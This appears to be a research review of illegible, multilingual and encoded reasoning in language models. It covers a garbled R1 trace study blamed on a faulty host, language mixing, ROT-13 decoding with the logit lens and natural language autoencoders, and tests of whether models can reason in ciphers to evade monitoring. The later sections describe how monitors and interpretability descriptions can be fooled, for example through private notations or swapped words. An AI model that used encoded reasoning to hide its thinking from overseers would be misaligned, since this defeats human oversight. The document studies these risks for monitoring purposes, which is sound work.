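Quantisation doesn't seem to explain the gap, because as far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts ran R1 at the same reduced precision of eight bits per number. The accuracy figures strengthen the argument, since they don't depend on the hosts' descriptions of their settings. A damaged copy of R1 should have done worse on the questions, but the copy that produced the clean traces did better. The garbled version could be the faithful one only if Novita were secretly running a better model.

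The difference was largest on questions where Jose's three traces had averaged 7 or more for illegibility. Targon's R1 got 78% of its answers wrong, and Novita's got 48% wrong. This comparison probably overstates Novita's advantage somewhat, because it selects the questions on which Targon's run went worst. Novita still did better in the overall figures, which don't have this problem, mostly because answers that were wrong on Targon were partly right on Novita.

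The evidence that Targon's setup was at fault is still indirect. Nobody has identified the error, and DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so there is no official version to compare with. But the rerun agrees with Emmons and colleagues, who found R1's traces almost perfectly legible. They only examined traces that led to correct answers, which would have excluded many garbled ones. If R1 really wrote this way, though, some garbled traces would have remained, since 18 of the 60 worst traces in Jose's run led to answers that were at least partly right.

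### How a server can garble a healthy model's text

A model's weights produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the host's software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The software usually excludes the least likely tokens before drawing, because many tokens would make no sense at any given point. An error in either step can make a good model produce nonsense.

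According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a faulty configuration on some of Claude's servers in August 2025 occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. A reader who didn't know about the fault could easily have mistaken this for a new behavior of the model. A separate bug sometimes dropped the most probable token. Whether it did so depended on things like which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

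A fault of this kind can also explain why the final responses in Jose's results were coherent, although their coherence seems to count against it. Suppose the software inserts a wrong token once in every thousand. The chance that a text of *n* tokens contains no wrong tokens is then 0.999ⁿ. A 300-token answer has about a 74% chance of being clean, while a 10,000-token trace will contain about ten wrong tokens and has almost no chance of being clean. The model also reads each wrong token as part of its own reasoning, so one error can lead to others. Von Recum and colleagues found that a model can usually recover after a burst of random characters.

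The same arithmetic offers a mundane explanation for why Jose's traces got worse on harder questions. Models generally write more when a question is hard, so a fault has more chances to occur. Jose also noticed that illegible text was rarer at a low temperature, which makes the software favour the most likely tokens. That fits a fault that lets unlikely tokens through, although a low temperature would probably make a correctly served model's text more legible too.

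### Jose's reply and a second attempt

Jose accepted the main criticism. In the comments on nostalgebraist's post, he called the case that the setup was bad "pretty convincing" and said that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He had relied on OpenRouter's labels when he should have tested the model's abilities on different hosts to see which was running it properly. He had also heard from others that the grader gave high illegibility scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow, though he thought this was a smaller problem. He wrote that with better calibration, the work would have been a "mildly interesting blogpost" about some of the results.

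He disagreed about how much one can conclude from the accuracy figures. He argued that garbled reasoning could be worse than clean reasoning and still be better than none, and he would find it worrying if a model could use text that its monitors can't read. Nostalgebraist agreed, and said the claim was only that the garbling didn't help R1 compared with reasoning in legible text. Nostalgebraist suspects that the garbled text also adds almost nothing compared with stopping the trace where the gibberish begins, but calls this a hunch and did not test it.

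Another researcher, working independently, had trouble reproducing the R1 result. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes how hard it is to get this behaviour from open models and the limits of using a language model to detect it. In a comment to Jose, the post's author reported that different graders gave inconsistent scores, and that traces might score high partly because they contained Chinese text, even where the Chinese made sense in context.

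The same researcher tried a gentler version of the prefilling experiment on QwQ, using complete traces instead of cut ones. The researcher gave the model a trace, had it answer several times and compared its accuracy with its usual accuracy on that question. Legibility had no apparent effect once the analysis controlled for the length of the reasoning. Without that control, less legible traces seemed to lead to better answers, probably because longer traces were both harder to read and more thorough. That pattern could have been mistaken for evidence that QwQ was reasoning through the illegible text.

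1a3orn also read hundreds of traces from models by DeepSeek, MiniMax and other developers, partly to try to reproduce Jose's findings, and never got unintelligible text in a way that "felt natural". The search was informal, but its result is consistent with the other two attempts.

### Which findings still stand

The result for R1 did not reproduce in a rerun. The paper's average is a fair record of what one host returned, but poor evidence about what DeepSeek's training produced.

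Jose's score for R1-Zero is also doubtful, because nobody has published a rerun of that part of the study. DeepSeek's report that R1-Zero mixed languages is separate evidence that it was hard to read, and DeepSeek gave R1 extra training to fix such problems. If that training worked, R1 should have been much more legible than R1-Zero. Jose's averages for the two models, 4.30 and 4.59, are surprisingly close, which makes sense if a fault had raised R1's score. It is unknown whether the fault also raised R1-Zero's score. Nostalgebraist remembers even R1-Zero as much more legible than o3.

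There is slightly more reason to trust QwQ's score. Jose thinks the results for Qwen models depend less on the host, but he isn't confident, and nostalgebraist doesn't know QwQ well enough to say. The second attempt did find traces that GPT-4o scored as less legible, but GPT-4o may penalise coherent Chinese.

Nobody has challenged the finding that Claude was more legible, but the cause is now less clear. Only Anthropic and its cloud partners run Claude, while many companies host the open-weight models, with varying care. Some of the difference in legibility could therefore come from how the models were hosted.

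Jose still thinks the removal test and the repeated samples suggest that models get some use out of illegible reasoning. Schoen adds that paraphrasing the illegible sections recovered performance in some cases in Jose's paper. If so, the models were probably using ordinary meaning that a rewording could preserve in those cases, as one would expect if the reasoning was sensible but had bad tokens scattered through it. A model that doesn't know a private code should not be able to preserve its meaning in a paraphrase.

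Schoen objects more generally to blaming each case of strange text on a separate technical fault, since a critic can always think of one afterwards. The objection has less force here because, before running the test, nostalgebraist predicted that the text would vary by host. But it is a good reason not to extend the hosting explanation to o3. OpenAI serves that model itself, and the rate of its odd words rose steeply during training, which a faulty customer-facing server can't explain. Jose thinks that Schoen's broader case about illegible reasoning holds up well without the R1 evidence.

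### Trying a second deployment

Anyone who finds a garbled trace should run the same prompt on another deployment of the model before trying to interpret the text. One run may not be enough, since some faults are intermittent. If only the first deployment produces garbled text, the text probably has no hidden meaning.

A second host can also be misconfigured, so it needs checking. The most useful check is to compare how well the model performs on each host, which Jose said he should have done. Even this can miss faults. Anthropic says that its evaluations failed to catch the August faults, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It has since added tests that check directly for unexpected characters.

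Reading the final answers also helps, because a software fault can affect any text the model writes. Researchers should also record which host handled each request. Jose's files included this for the main R1 run, and without it nostalgebraist could not have known that all the garbled traces came from Targon.

A private model has fewer hosts to choose from, but there may still be more than one. The fault that put Thai and Chinese characters into Claude's replies affected only Anthropic's own service, so a user who sent the same prompt to the same model through Amazon or Google at the time would not have seen it.

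## Reasoning that switches between human languages

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero occasionally combined English and Chinese in a single reasoning trace. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model, which had learned from text in several languages, especially English and Chinese. During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero earned equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. Neither reward depended on the language, so neither discouraged mixing.

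### The language-consistency reward

DeepSeek made two changes for R1. It first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. During reinforcement learning it then added a language-consistency reward:

R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the trace)

The total reward is the sum of this fraction and the other rewards. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, leaving aside the format reward. If the target language is English, a correct 400-word trace with 40 Chinese words earns 0.9 for consistency and 1.9 in total, while a correct trace entirely in English earns 2. A correct trace that is half Chinese earns 1.5, which is still more than the 1 point for a wrong answer with a trace entirely in English. On this scale, the consistency reward matters most when the model can solve the problem in either language.

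The formula checks which language the words belong to, not whether they make sense. o3's "disclaim disclaim illusions" would get full marks for English.

DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward on a model much smaller than R1, with 7 billion parameters, that it had fine-tuned on R1-style data. It trained this model with and without the reward. Language consistency held steady with the reward and gradually declined without it. The version trained with the reward scored about the same as the other on a maths benchmark and slightly lower on a coding one. Later papers cite this result as evidence that enforcing one language made R1 itself worse, but DeepSeek did not run the comparison on R1.

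The reward did not eliminate mixing. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, still found it in R1, most of all when the prompts were in French. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, found more mixing in R1 than in R1-Zero. On maths problems in Chinese, R1 switched languages in 27.1% of its answers and R1-Zero in 10.9%. They suspect the difference came from their decoding settings, which always picked the most likely next token. They also accessed both models through OpenRouter, so differences between hosts could have contributed.

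### What later models do

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports a measurement by Apollo Research, which found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. At those rates, a 10,000-token trace would contain about 55 such tokens on average, compared with one or two for GPT-5. The foreign words often fitted the meaning of the English around them, but they were also more common when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, so a reader can't judge from a foreign word alone whether the reasoning is going well. Counting non-Latin tokens is also a rough measure of language mixing, because it misses words from languages that use the Latin script, such as Spanish and German.

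Models put foreign words into English reasoning less often than they reason in English about prompts in other languages. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) collected about 14,000 traces from 17 models, using prompts in 23 languages. Prompts in most of these languages led to reasoning dominated by English, but Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts often led to reasoning dominated by Chinese. Chinese is not closely related to any of those three, so similarity between languages can't explain this. The large amount of English and Chinese in the training data is a more likely reason. Models often quoted part of the prompt in its original language and then reasoned about it in a language they handled better.

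Wang and colleagues found that models usually return to the prompt's language for the final answer, which training supervises more closely than the reasoning.

### Forcing a model to use one language

To test whether switching languages helps, researchers have prevented models from doing it. Before each token is picked, software excludes all tokens in the unwanted language. The weights and the question stay the same, so any reliable change in accuracy comes from the restriction.

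Li and colleagues studied language switching in QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of the Qwen team's reasoning model. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the model switched languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese prompts but only 0.6% of those to English prompts. Blocking English lowered accuracy on the Chinese prompts by 5.6 percentage points, or about 28 problems, but raised it on fill-in-the-blank maths questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam.

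Wang and colleagues restricted the script, which is easier to control than the language because tokens from different scripts don't overlap. They gave logic puzzles in six languages to three models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning smaller models on R1's outputs. The puzzles were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

| Study | Prompts | Allowed in the reasoning | Effect on accuracy |
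|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Chinese, MATH500 | Chinese only | Down 5.6 points |
| Li and colleagues | Chinese, Gaokao | Chinese only | Up |
| Wang and colleagues | Chinese puzzles | Chinese characters only | Little change |
| Wang and colleagues | Chinese puzzles | Latin script only | Down |
| Wang and colleagues | English or French puzzles | Latin script only | Little change |
| Wang and colleagues | English or French puzzles | Chinese characters only | Down |
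| Wang and colleagues | Hindi puzzles | Latin script only | Up by at least 44% in relative terms |
| Wang and colleagues | Hindi puzzles | Hindi's own script only | Lowest of all |

These results mostly fit the explanation that a model reasons best in the language where it has learned most about that kind of problem. Gaokao questions, for example, appear mainly in Chinese in the training data. Switching into the better language would then help, switching out of it would hurt, and mixing languages would have no benefit of its own. Wang and colleagues came closest to testing this last point when they allowed both Latin and Chinese scripts for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese prompts. Accuracy was no better than with just one of the two scripts.

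Li and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that mixing is a deliberate strategy. They trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether a switch would help, then used it to block or force switches. Accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on the Gaokao questions, averaged over five ways of splitting the data. But on unseen Gaokao questions, the classifier scored 0.00014, with a standard deviation of 0.0040, on a scale where zero means that its good and bad decisions cancel out. It's hard to credit the accuracy gain to well-chosen switches when the classifier could barely tell which ones would help.

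The 5.6-point drop may also have little to do with English being better for maths. QwQ-32B-Preview often uses English stock phrases such as "wait a minute" in its Chinese reasoning. Blocking English removes these phrases, and von Recum and colleagues found that accuracy falls when a paraphrase removes expressions of doubt. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a hard restriction may itself lower performance.

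Lin and Jurgens let the models switch languages freely and examined which traces ended in correct answers, accounting for differences between models, languages and questions. Traces were more likely to end in correct answers when their foreign words had the right meaning, and less likely when they switched erratically. How naturally the words fitted into the sentence had no significant relationship with correctness. These are correlations, so accurate wording may not be what causes correct answers. A model that understands a problem will probably choose more accurate words in any language.

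### Reward or training data?

Outcome-based training can make a model switch languages more often. Li and colleagues found that a small model switched more as reinforcement learning went on. Among attempts at the same problem, those that mixed languages also scored higher. The training method compares each attempt with others in its group, so it made mixed-language attempts more likely, whether or not switching caused the higher scores. The team calls its claim about reinforcement learning preliminary because the public models it compared also differ in other ways.

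Models can also learn to mix languages by imitation. Wang and colleagues compared three distilled models, which DeepSeek had made by supervised fine-tuning, with the models they were built from, and all three mixed languages more on average. Training data seems to determine which languages a model can usefully switch between, while outcome-based rewards allow switching and sometimes favour attempts that include it.

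Wang and colleagues also examined the largest of these models with the logit lens, a method that reads a model's internal state at an intermediate layer as if it were about to produce a word. When the prompt was in Hindi, the most likely word was mostly in Latin script, and Hindi's own script appeared only in the final layers. Reasoning that switches from Hindi into English may therefore reveal more of the model's internal processing, not conceal it, compared with reasoning that stays in Hindi.

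### Claude Opus 4.6 and the Russian reply

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. The card does not separately report how often the reasoning text switched languages.

The model replied in Russian to one prompt, a despairing message from someone awake at 3 a.m., drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room. The investigators found signs of Russian earlier in the sentence than "vodka", the most obvious candidate for the trigger. They used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal state in words, on each token of the text. Its description already mentioned Russian at "next", and described broken English, "likely translated from Russian", at "sitting". A sparse autoencoder, which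 separates the internal state into recognisable concepts, also showed a concept for Russia becoming active at "next".

Anthropic repeated the oracle analysis on a total of five transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the descriptions referred to the new language long before the model wrote anything in it. The system card concludes that the model was guessing the user's native language, but doesn't explain where this habit came from.

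Three months later, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) identified the missing cause in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. Because it settled on a language so early and on such thin evidence, they suspected that its supervised fine-tuning data included faulty examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language. They later found training data like this.

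An invented example shows how such data could teach the habit. A Spanish speaker writes "Tengo 30 años", a clumsy translation turns it into "I have 30 years", and the reply stays in Spanish. A model trained on the reply can predict its language only from the Spanish-like phrasing of the English. After many such examples, the model will respond to hints of another language in ordinary English prompts by answering in that language.

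The evidence for this cause is strong because the investigators described the faulty data before finding it. Anthropic's public summary states that the data caused the switching, while the paper more cautiously calls the data corroboration. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would be the most direct test.

The descriptions of the model's internal state need more caution. The paper's method has one model describe an internal state in words and another reconstruct the state from the description. This method is probably a version of the oracle in the system card, so the two accounts aren't independent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contain false details, and they put more trust in themes that recur across many tokens. References to the reply's language did recur, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The champagne test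 and the faulty data don't depend on this method.

### What translation can miss

Foreign words are the easiest kind of unusual text to decode because their meanings are already documented. Anyone who knows Chinese or has a dictionary can translate 所以 as "so" without having seen the model's other traces. Nobody can interpret o3's "marinade" that way, and a reader has to work out a cipher's rule before reading the text. Automated monitors can usually process common languages too, so a switch into Chinese hides little from them.

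A correct translation can still lose part of the meaning. In one trace that Li and colleagues quote, QwQ-32B-Preview writes a Chinese sentence about division when *x* = 0 but uses the English word "undefined", which avoids the ambiguity of two Chinese equivalents. 无意义 can also mean "meaningless" in the everyday sense, and 未定义 can suggest "not yet defined". If a trace contained 无意义, a translator might write "this is meaningless", and a reader could mistake a statement about division by zero for the model giving up on its approach.

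Translation can also hide mistakes. Lin and Jurgens found that mixed-language reasoning about Burmese prompts read naturally but was less accurate in its choice of words. A translator who silently corrects a wrong word to fit the context removes an error that might explain a wrong answer.

Translating a whole trace into English also removes the language switches. QwQ-32B-Preview sometimes changed language completely when it got stuck, and often still failed to solve the problem. A reader who has only the translation can't see where the model switched, so it helps to keep the original alongside it.

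## A model trained to reason in ROT-13 and how its text was decoded

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tested whether someone who doesn't know a cipher's rule can recover the text from a model's internal state while it writes. They trained a model to reason in a cipher they had chosen, so they could check every reconstruction against the correct translation.

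### Teaching a model the cipher

They chose the thirteen-place shift ROT-13. With the letters numbered from a = 0 to z = 25, a letter at position *p* moves to position

*c* = (*p* + 13) mod 26

where "mod 26" means starting again from a after z. "Albany" becomes "Nyonal". The a (0) becomes n (13), and the final y (24) goes to 37, which is 26 + 11, and so becomes l (11). Two shifts of thirteen make a full circle, so applying the rule again decodes the text.

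Fang and Marks first tried prompting Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models to reason in ROT-13. One version of the prompt included a table of letters and a worked example. None of the four models could reason legibly in ROT-13, even about the capital of Hawaii. Claude 3.5 Haiku could, but the experiment required access to the model's internal states, and Anthropic keeps its weights private.

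They therefore used supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The model first answered ordinary user prompts, reasoning in English. A script then converted the reasoning to ROT-13 and left the answers unchanged, and the model trained on about 85,500 of the resulting examples.

The test had 50 questions, each requiring two intermediate facts. To name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, for example, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California. Allowing for small misspellings, the decoded traces contained the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time. The model answered 72% of the questions correctly.

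These figures may be slightly too low because the answer key contains mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 45 of the questions, and the key lists Ralph Bunche's birthplace as Georgia instead of Detroit and Elizabeth Blackwell's as New York instead of England. The paper also gives no score for the original model on the same questions, so it's unclear how much the cipher reduced accuracy. These problems hardly affect the decoding experiment, which compares each reconstruction with what the model wrote, whether or not it was correct.

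### The logit lens

The main decoding tool was the logit lens, introduced in 2020 by nostalgebraist, who later reran the R1 study. At each token, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers that every layer updates. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by its output matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the model turns these scores into probabilities.

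The logit lens does this last step early:

1. Run the model and save its internal state *h* after some intermediate layer.
2. Rescale *h* in the way the model rescales its final state.
3. Multiply the result by the output matrix *W*.
4. Convert the scores to probabilities and read off the likeliest token.

The probabilities are softmax(*W* · norm(*h*)), where softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For example, the rescaled state might be (2, 1) and the vocabulary might have three tokens, whose rows of *W* are (1, 1) for "Albany", (1, −1) for "Boston" and (0, 1) for "Ny". The scores would then be 3, 1 and 1, which gives "Albany" a probability of 79% and the other two about 11% each.

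From the intermediate layers of the ROT-13 model onwards, the lens's most likely token was often the English translation of the ROT-13 word that the model was partway through writing. This was not guaranteed, because the model does not output words from its middle layers. Fang and Marks measured the probability that the lens gave to the correct English word, averaged over the traces for all 50 questions. It was low at layer 40 and peaked around layer 58 of 80.

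The model plausibly selects an English word and then converts it to ROT-13 in its last layers. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when a model reasoned in Hindi, with Hindi script appearing only in the final layers.

A second method also showed that the model represents the encoded text similarly to plain English. Fang and Marks recorded the model's internal state as it read "Sally Ride" in English, then searched the encoded traces for similar states. The similarity peaked where the trace mentioned her in ROT-13, most clearly around layer 20. But this search only works for someone who already suspects that the trace mentions Sally Ride.

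### Rebuilding a readable transcript

A ROT-13 word usually takes several tokens, and the lens often gives the same English word at each of them. The automated pipeline therefore takes the most likely word at every token and drops the repeats. A small model, Llama-8B, is then prompted to reconstruct the original text from the resulting list. The prompt describes the list as a corrupted transcript and doesn't mention ROT-13 or include the question. A larger model then grades the reconstruction from 0 to 10 for similarity to the true translation.

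The table shows the start of one trace, about the US president in 1905.

| Version | Opening words |
|---|---|
| As the model wrote it | Bxnl, fb V arrq gb svther bhg gur pncvgny |
| Decoded by rule | Okay, so I need to figure out the capital |
| Lens at layer 40 | cul IL autiful Molly ahoma asked WC ond |
| Lens at layer 60 | so need ((( q figure answer out g what |
| Lens at layer 58, confident tokens only | nl so figure out capital city state where |

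Reconstructions from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging over layers 54 to 62 barely helped, but discarding tokens that scored below a threshold improved the results significantly.

The pipeline never receives the cipher's rule, but Fang and Marks used the known translations to find that layer 58 worked best. An investigator without the key would have to choose a layer by how readable its output was. That would probably have worked here, because layer 60 gives clearly more sensible English than layer 40.

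The reconstructions convey the general line of reasoning well, but their details are unreliable. For a question about the secretary of state in 2009, the trace named only Hillary Clinton. The lens output contained "Cond" four times before the first "Clinton", presumably for Condoleezza Rice, who held the office until 20 January that year. Llama-8B then wrote that Rice was secretary of state under George W. Bush, although its list included "Barack Obama". A few sentences later, it switched to Clinton without explanation.

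Part of this error may be informative. If "Cond" stands for Condoleezza, the model's internal state represented Rice as a candidate, though the model never wrote her name. The lens decodes the internal state, so its output can differ from a translation of the text.

Other mistakes came only from the rewriting. For the question about Sally Ride, Llama-8B added her birth year, which is correct but not in the trace. It also wrote that she was born in Sacramento, when the trace said only California. The reconstruction left out the trace's remark that some astronauts come from Texas or Florida, even though both state names were in the lens output.

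The decoding also loses small words. In the trace about 1905, the model wrote that the capital was Albany, "not New York City". The filtered lens output drops the "not" and has "Albany longer York City". Losing a "not" would hardly change a grade for overall similarity, but in a trace about whether to delete a file, it would reverse the meaning.

### Three ways to decode a trace

| Method | What it requires | Main weakness |
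|---|---|---|
| Apply a known rule | The trace and the rule | No use until someone identifies the rule |
| Ask a model to translate | The trace and a capable model | The translation may contain guesses |
| Read internal states | The model's weights and the trace | Recovers the gist better than the details |

When the encoding follows a known rule, reversing that rule is the best way to decode the text. It is exact, takes little compute, and preserves the model's own misspellings. A 26-letter alphabet has only 25 possible shifts, so a script can try all of them on a suspicious passage almost instantly.

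A model can sometimes translate text in a cipher that nobody has identified, although models vary in how well they handle ciphers. Spelling out the procedure helps. For example, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses a prompt that decodes "fgnl" into "stay" one letter at a time. Even so, a model may replace a word in the text with a likely one, and the result will still read smoothly. The best check is to encode the translation again and compare it with the original. Encoding it requires knowing the cipher's rule, so the translating model should have to state the rule it used.

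Reading internal states doesn't require the decoding rule, but it does require the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on o3 or Claude. The method also has a theoretical limit. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that for any fact the transcript settles, an internal state can't contain more information than the transcript does. So once a reader has the rule, internal states add nothing about what the text says, though they may still show something the text leaves out.

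The limit is on the information present, and a weak reader may not find all of it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It did better with descriptions of its own internal states than with the essays. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone than Qwen3-8B did.

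### Turning internal states into sentences

Those descriptions came from a natural language autoencoder, the Anthropic method that helped explain Claude's Russian reply. It returns several short passages of English for each internal state, while the logit lens returns single tokens. A verbaliser writes the description, and a reconstructor rebuilds the state from it. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training rewards them when the rebuilt state is close to the original.

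Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean state)

A score of 0 means doing no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their versions for three Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

The tool is meant to make models easier to read, but this objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the score went up, because the two copies had developed a private notation. The team prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and penalising the verbaliser for drifting away from that style. In the finished versions, rewording the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly,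 so the descriptions probably contain little hidden code.

A readable description can still be wrong. The easiest way to check one is to compare its claims about the input with the input itself. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's states got general topics right about 64% of the time and specific quotes or numbers only 24%. With encoded reasoning, this check works only for the readable parts, such as the prompt and the final answer.

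Another check is to delete a claim and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. On average, deleting a true claim worsens it more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true.

A stronger check is to change the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the description of its internal state at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit-related words in the description with mouse-related ones, such as "cheese" for "carrots". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's internal state. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match.

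Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that only interventions of this kind test whether a description is true. A good reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the state, as a library call number identifies a book without revealing the plot. They caution that even an intervention may not confirm the description, because an edit may work by adding new content to the state, as a new instruction in the prompt would. The model's response would then show that the state affects behaviour, but not that the description was accurate.

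Denamganaï argues formally that a reconstruction score doesn't measure whether human readers would understand the text correctly. Suppose the verbaliser swapped "refuse" and "comply" in its text, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the state. Every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a human reader would be misled whenever either word appeared.

Denamganaï also measured how much the descriptions help a reader. A language model acting as judge had to distinguish the true account of a conversation from fluent versions with one or two claims altered. A score of 0% means the evidence helped no more than evidence from an unrelated conversation, and 100% means a perfect ranking. The judge scored 12% for one model and about 25% for another when given the autoencoder's description. It scored between 92% and 100% with the transcript and at most 7% with the logit lens.

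That last figure and the ROT-13 result come from very different tasks, so they don't necessarily conflict. Denamganaï's judge had to recover details of a whole conversation from the output of a single internal state. Fang and Marks used the state at every token and needed each one to yield only the word the model was writing.

Changes to training may make false claims less common. Bazzani and Mossing substantially improved accuracy by adding a short final stage of training in which they used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Longer training on reconstruction alone also made the descriptions worse on some of their tests, including one on mathematical reasoning, even though the reconstruction score kept improving.

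The autoencoder also requires much more compute than the logit lens. Its verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for every internal state, so describing each step of a 10,000-token trace would take about five million tokens. The logit lens needs only one extra matrix multiplication per token. For a long encoded trace, it would make sense to run the lens on every token and use the autoencoder only where the lens output is suspicious or unclear.

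### Would this work on a code the model invented?

ROT-13 is close to the easiest case for these methods. Each encoded word has exactly one English counterpart, because a script converted English reasoning into the training examples. Fine-tuning trained only a small set of additional weights and left the output matrix unchanged, so the logit lens could still recover the English words. Fang and Marks warn that this kind of training may favour a solution in which the model keeps most of its original internal representations. The model may have learned little more than how to encode each word just before output.

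A code that arose during reinforcement learning could be quite different from ROT-13. One token might stand for three steps of algebra, or for a distinction that English has no word for. The logit lens can only output tokens from the vocabulary, so at best it would return a loosely related word. A natural language autoencoder might do better because it can write whole sentences, but it learns its style from English summaries. If it fluently described something with no English equivalent, it would be hard to tell whether the description was accurate or invented.

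Some evidence suggests that autoencoders still work on models that have been trained further. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned to conceal a secret word. They applied an autoencoder to the difference between each model's internal states and those of the original model, and recovered the word for most of the models, though the secret was again a single word.

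The logit lens sometimes fails on ordinary text, so unreadable output from it would not prove that a model had stopped using English internally. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Using the lens also assumes that a concept is represented the same way in every layer, but the representation can change from one layer to the next.

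*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which corrects for the shift by estimating how a state at each layer affects the words the model later produces. In an example from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a model describes a boot striking a sphere while avoiding the word "ball". At a middle layer, the logit lens shows only fragments of punctuation, while the Jacobian lens gives the name of the sport a probability of 0.54. The Jacobian lens is therefore worth trying before concluding that a trace has no underlying English. In its basic form it also returns only single tokens, so it would have the same trouble with a code that combines several ideas into one.

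Fang and Marks suggest repeating the experiment with a model that learns its encoding through reinforcement learning. The published ROT-13 results show only that the English word in the model's internal state and the encoded word in its output occur together. An intervention could strengthen this result. If an experimenter replaced "Albany" with "Boston" in the internal state at layer 58 and the model then wrote "Obfgba" ("Boston" in ROT-13), that would show that the model uses the English word to produce the encoded one.

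## Tests of whether models can reason in ciphers

Fang and Marks's ROT-13 model only had to answer questions that required two facts each. A reader who finds a trace that looks encrypted needs to know whether models can solve harder problems in a cipher, and whether they can do so in ciphers less familiar than ROT-13.

Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026), in *All Code, No Thought*, tested 28 ciphers on up to 10 models. They prompted and fine-tuned the models to reason in each cipher and measured the models' accuracy on maths problems when reasoning that way. They count translation and compression as ciphers, as well as letter substitution.

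### Why reading a cipher is easier than reasoning in one

The models could often translate a ciphered passage correctly into English, but their accuracy on maths problems could still drop significantly when they had to reason in the same cipher.

One likely reason is that translation doesn't require solving a problem. In ROT-13, the line "the remainder is 147" becomes "gur erznvaqre vf 147". A model translating that line only has to replace each word. A model writing it while solving a problem has to do the division, choose the words and spell them in the cipher, with the same fixed stack of layers for each token. It then has to recognise "erznvaqre" as the remainder before it can use the result in the next step. A wrong word in a trace can also cause errors in every later step, whereas in a translation it spoils only that word.

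This fits Fang and Marks's evidence that their model chose English words first and converted them to ROT-13 in its last layers. Any layers used for the conversion are probably less available for the maths.

If a model can read more ciphers than it can reason in, a second copy could probably read any standard cipher that the first reasons in well, which helps anyone who monitors the model. This may not hold for notation that a model picks up in training, since o3 could not explain its own odd words.

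### Common and rare ciphers

In tests by Guo and colleagues, the strongest models could reason accurately in well-known ciphers such as ROT-13, but even they struggled with lesser-known ones. A model's ability to reason in a cipher correlated with how common the cipher is in pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns language. Familiarity is not enough by itself, though, since the four open models that Fang and Marks first prompted could not reason legibly in ROT-13, one of the best-known ciphers.

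The correlation also does not show how much of the effect comes from familiarity. Well-known ciphers tend to be simple, and simplicity would help a model even if it had rarely seen the cipher. Shifting letters by seven places is as simple as shifting them by thirteen, but people use it much less. A large difference in accuracy between the two would therefore suggest an effect of familiarity.

The models' ability to reason in ciphers improved only slowly with more fine-tuning data. A model is therefore unlikely to become good at a rare cipher from a few training examples. Guo and colleagues conclude that ciphered reasoning may be an ineffective way for current models to evade monitoring.

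That conclusion applies best to ciphers that people design and a model has to adopt all at once. Notation that develops during reinforcement learning could change gradually into whatever is easiest for the model to use. It might drop small words first and shorten common phrases later, without requiring the model to apply a rule letter by letter.

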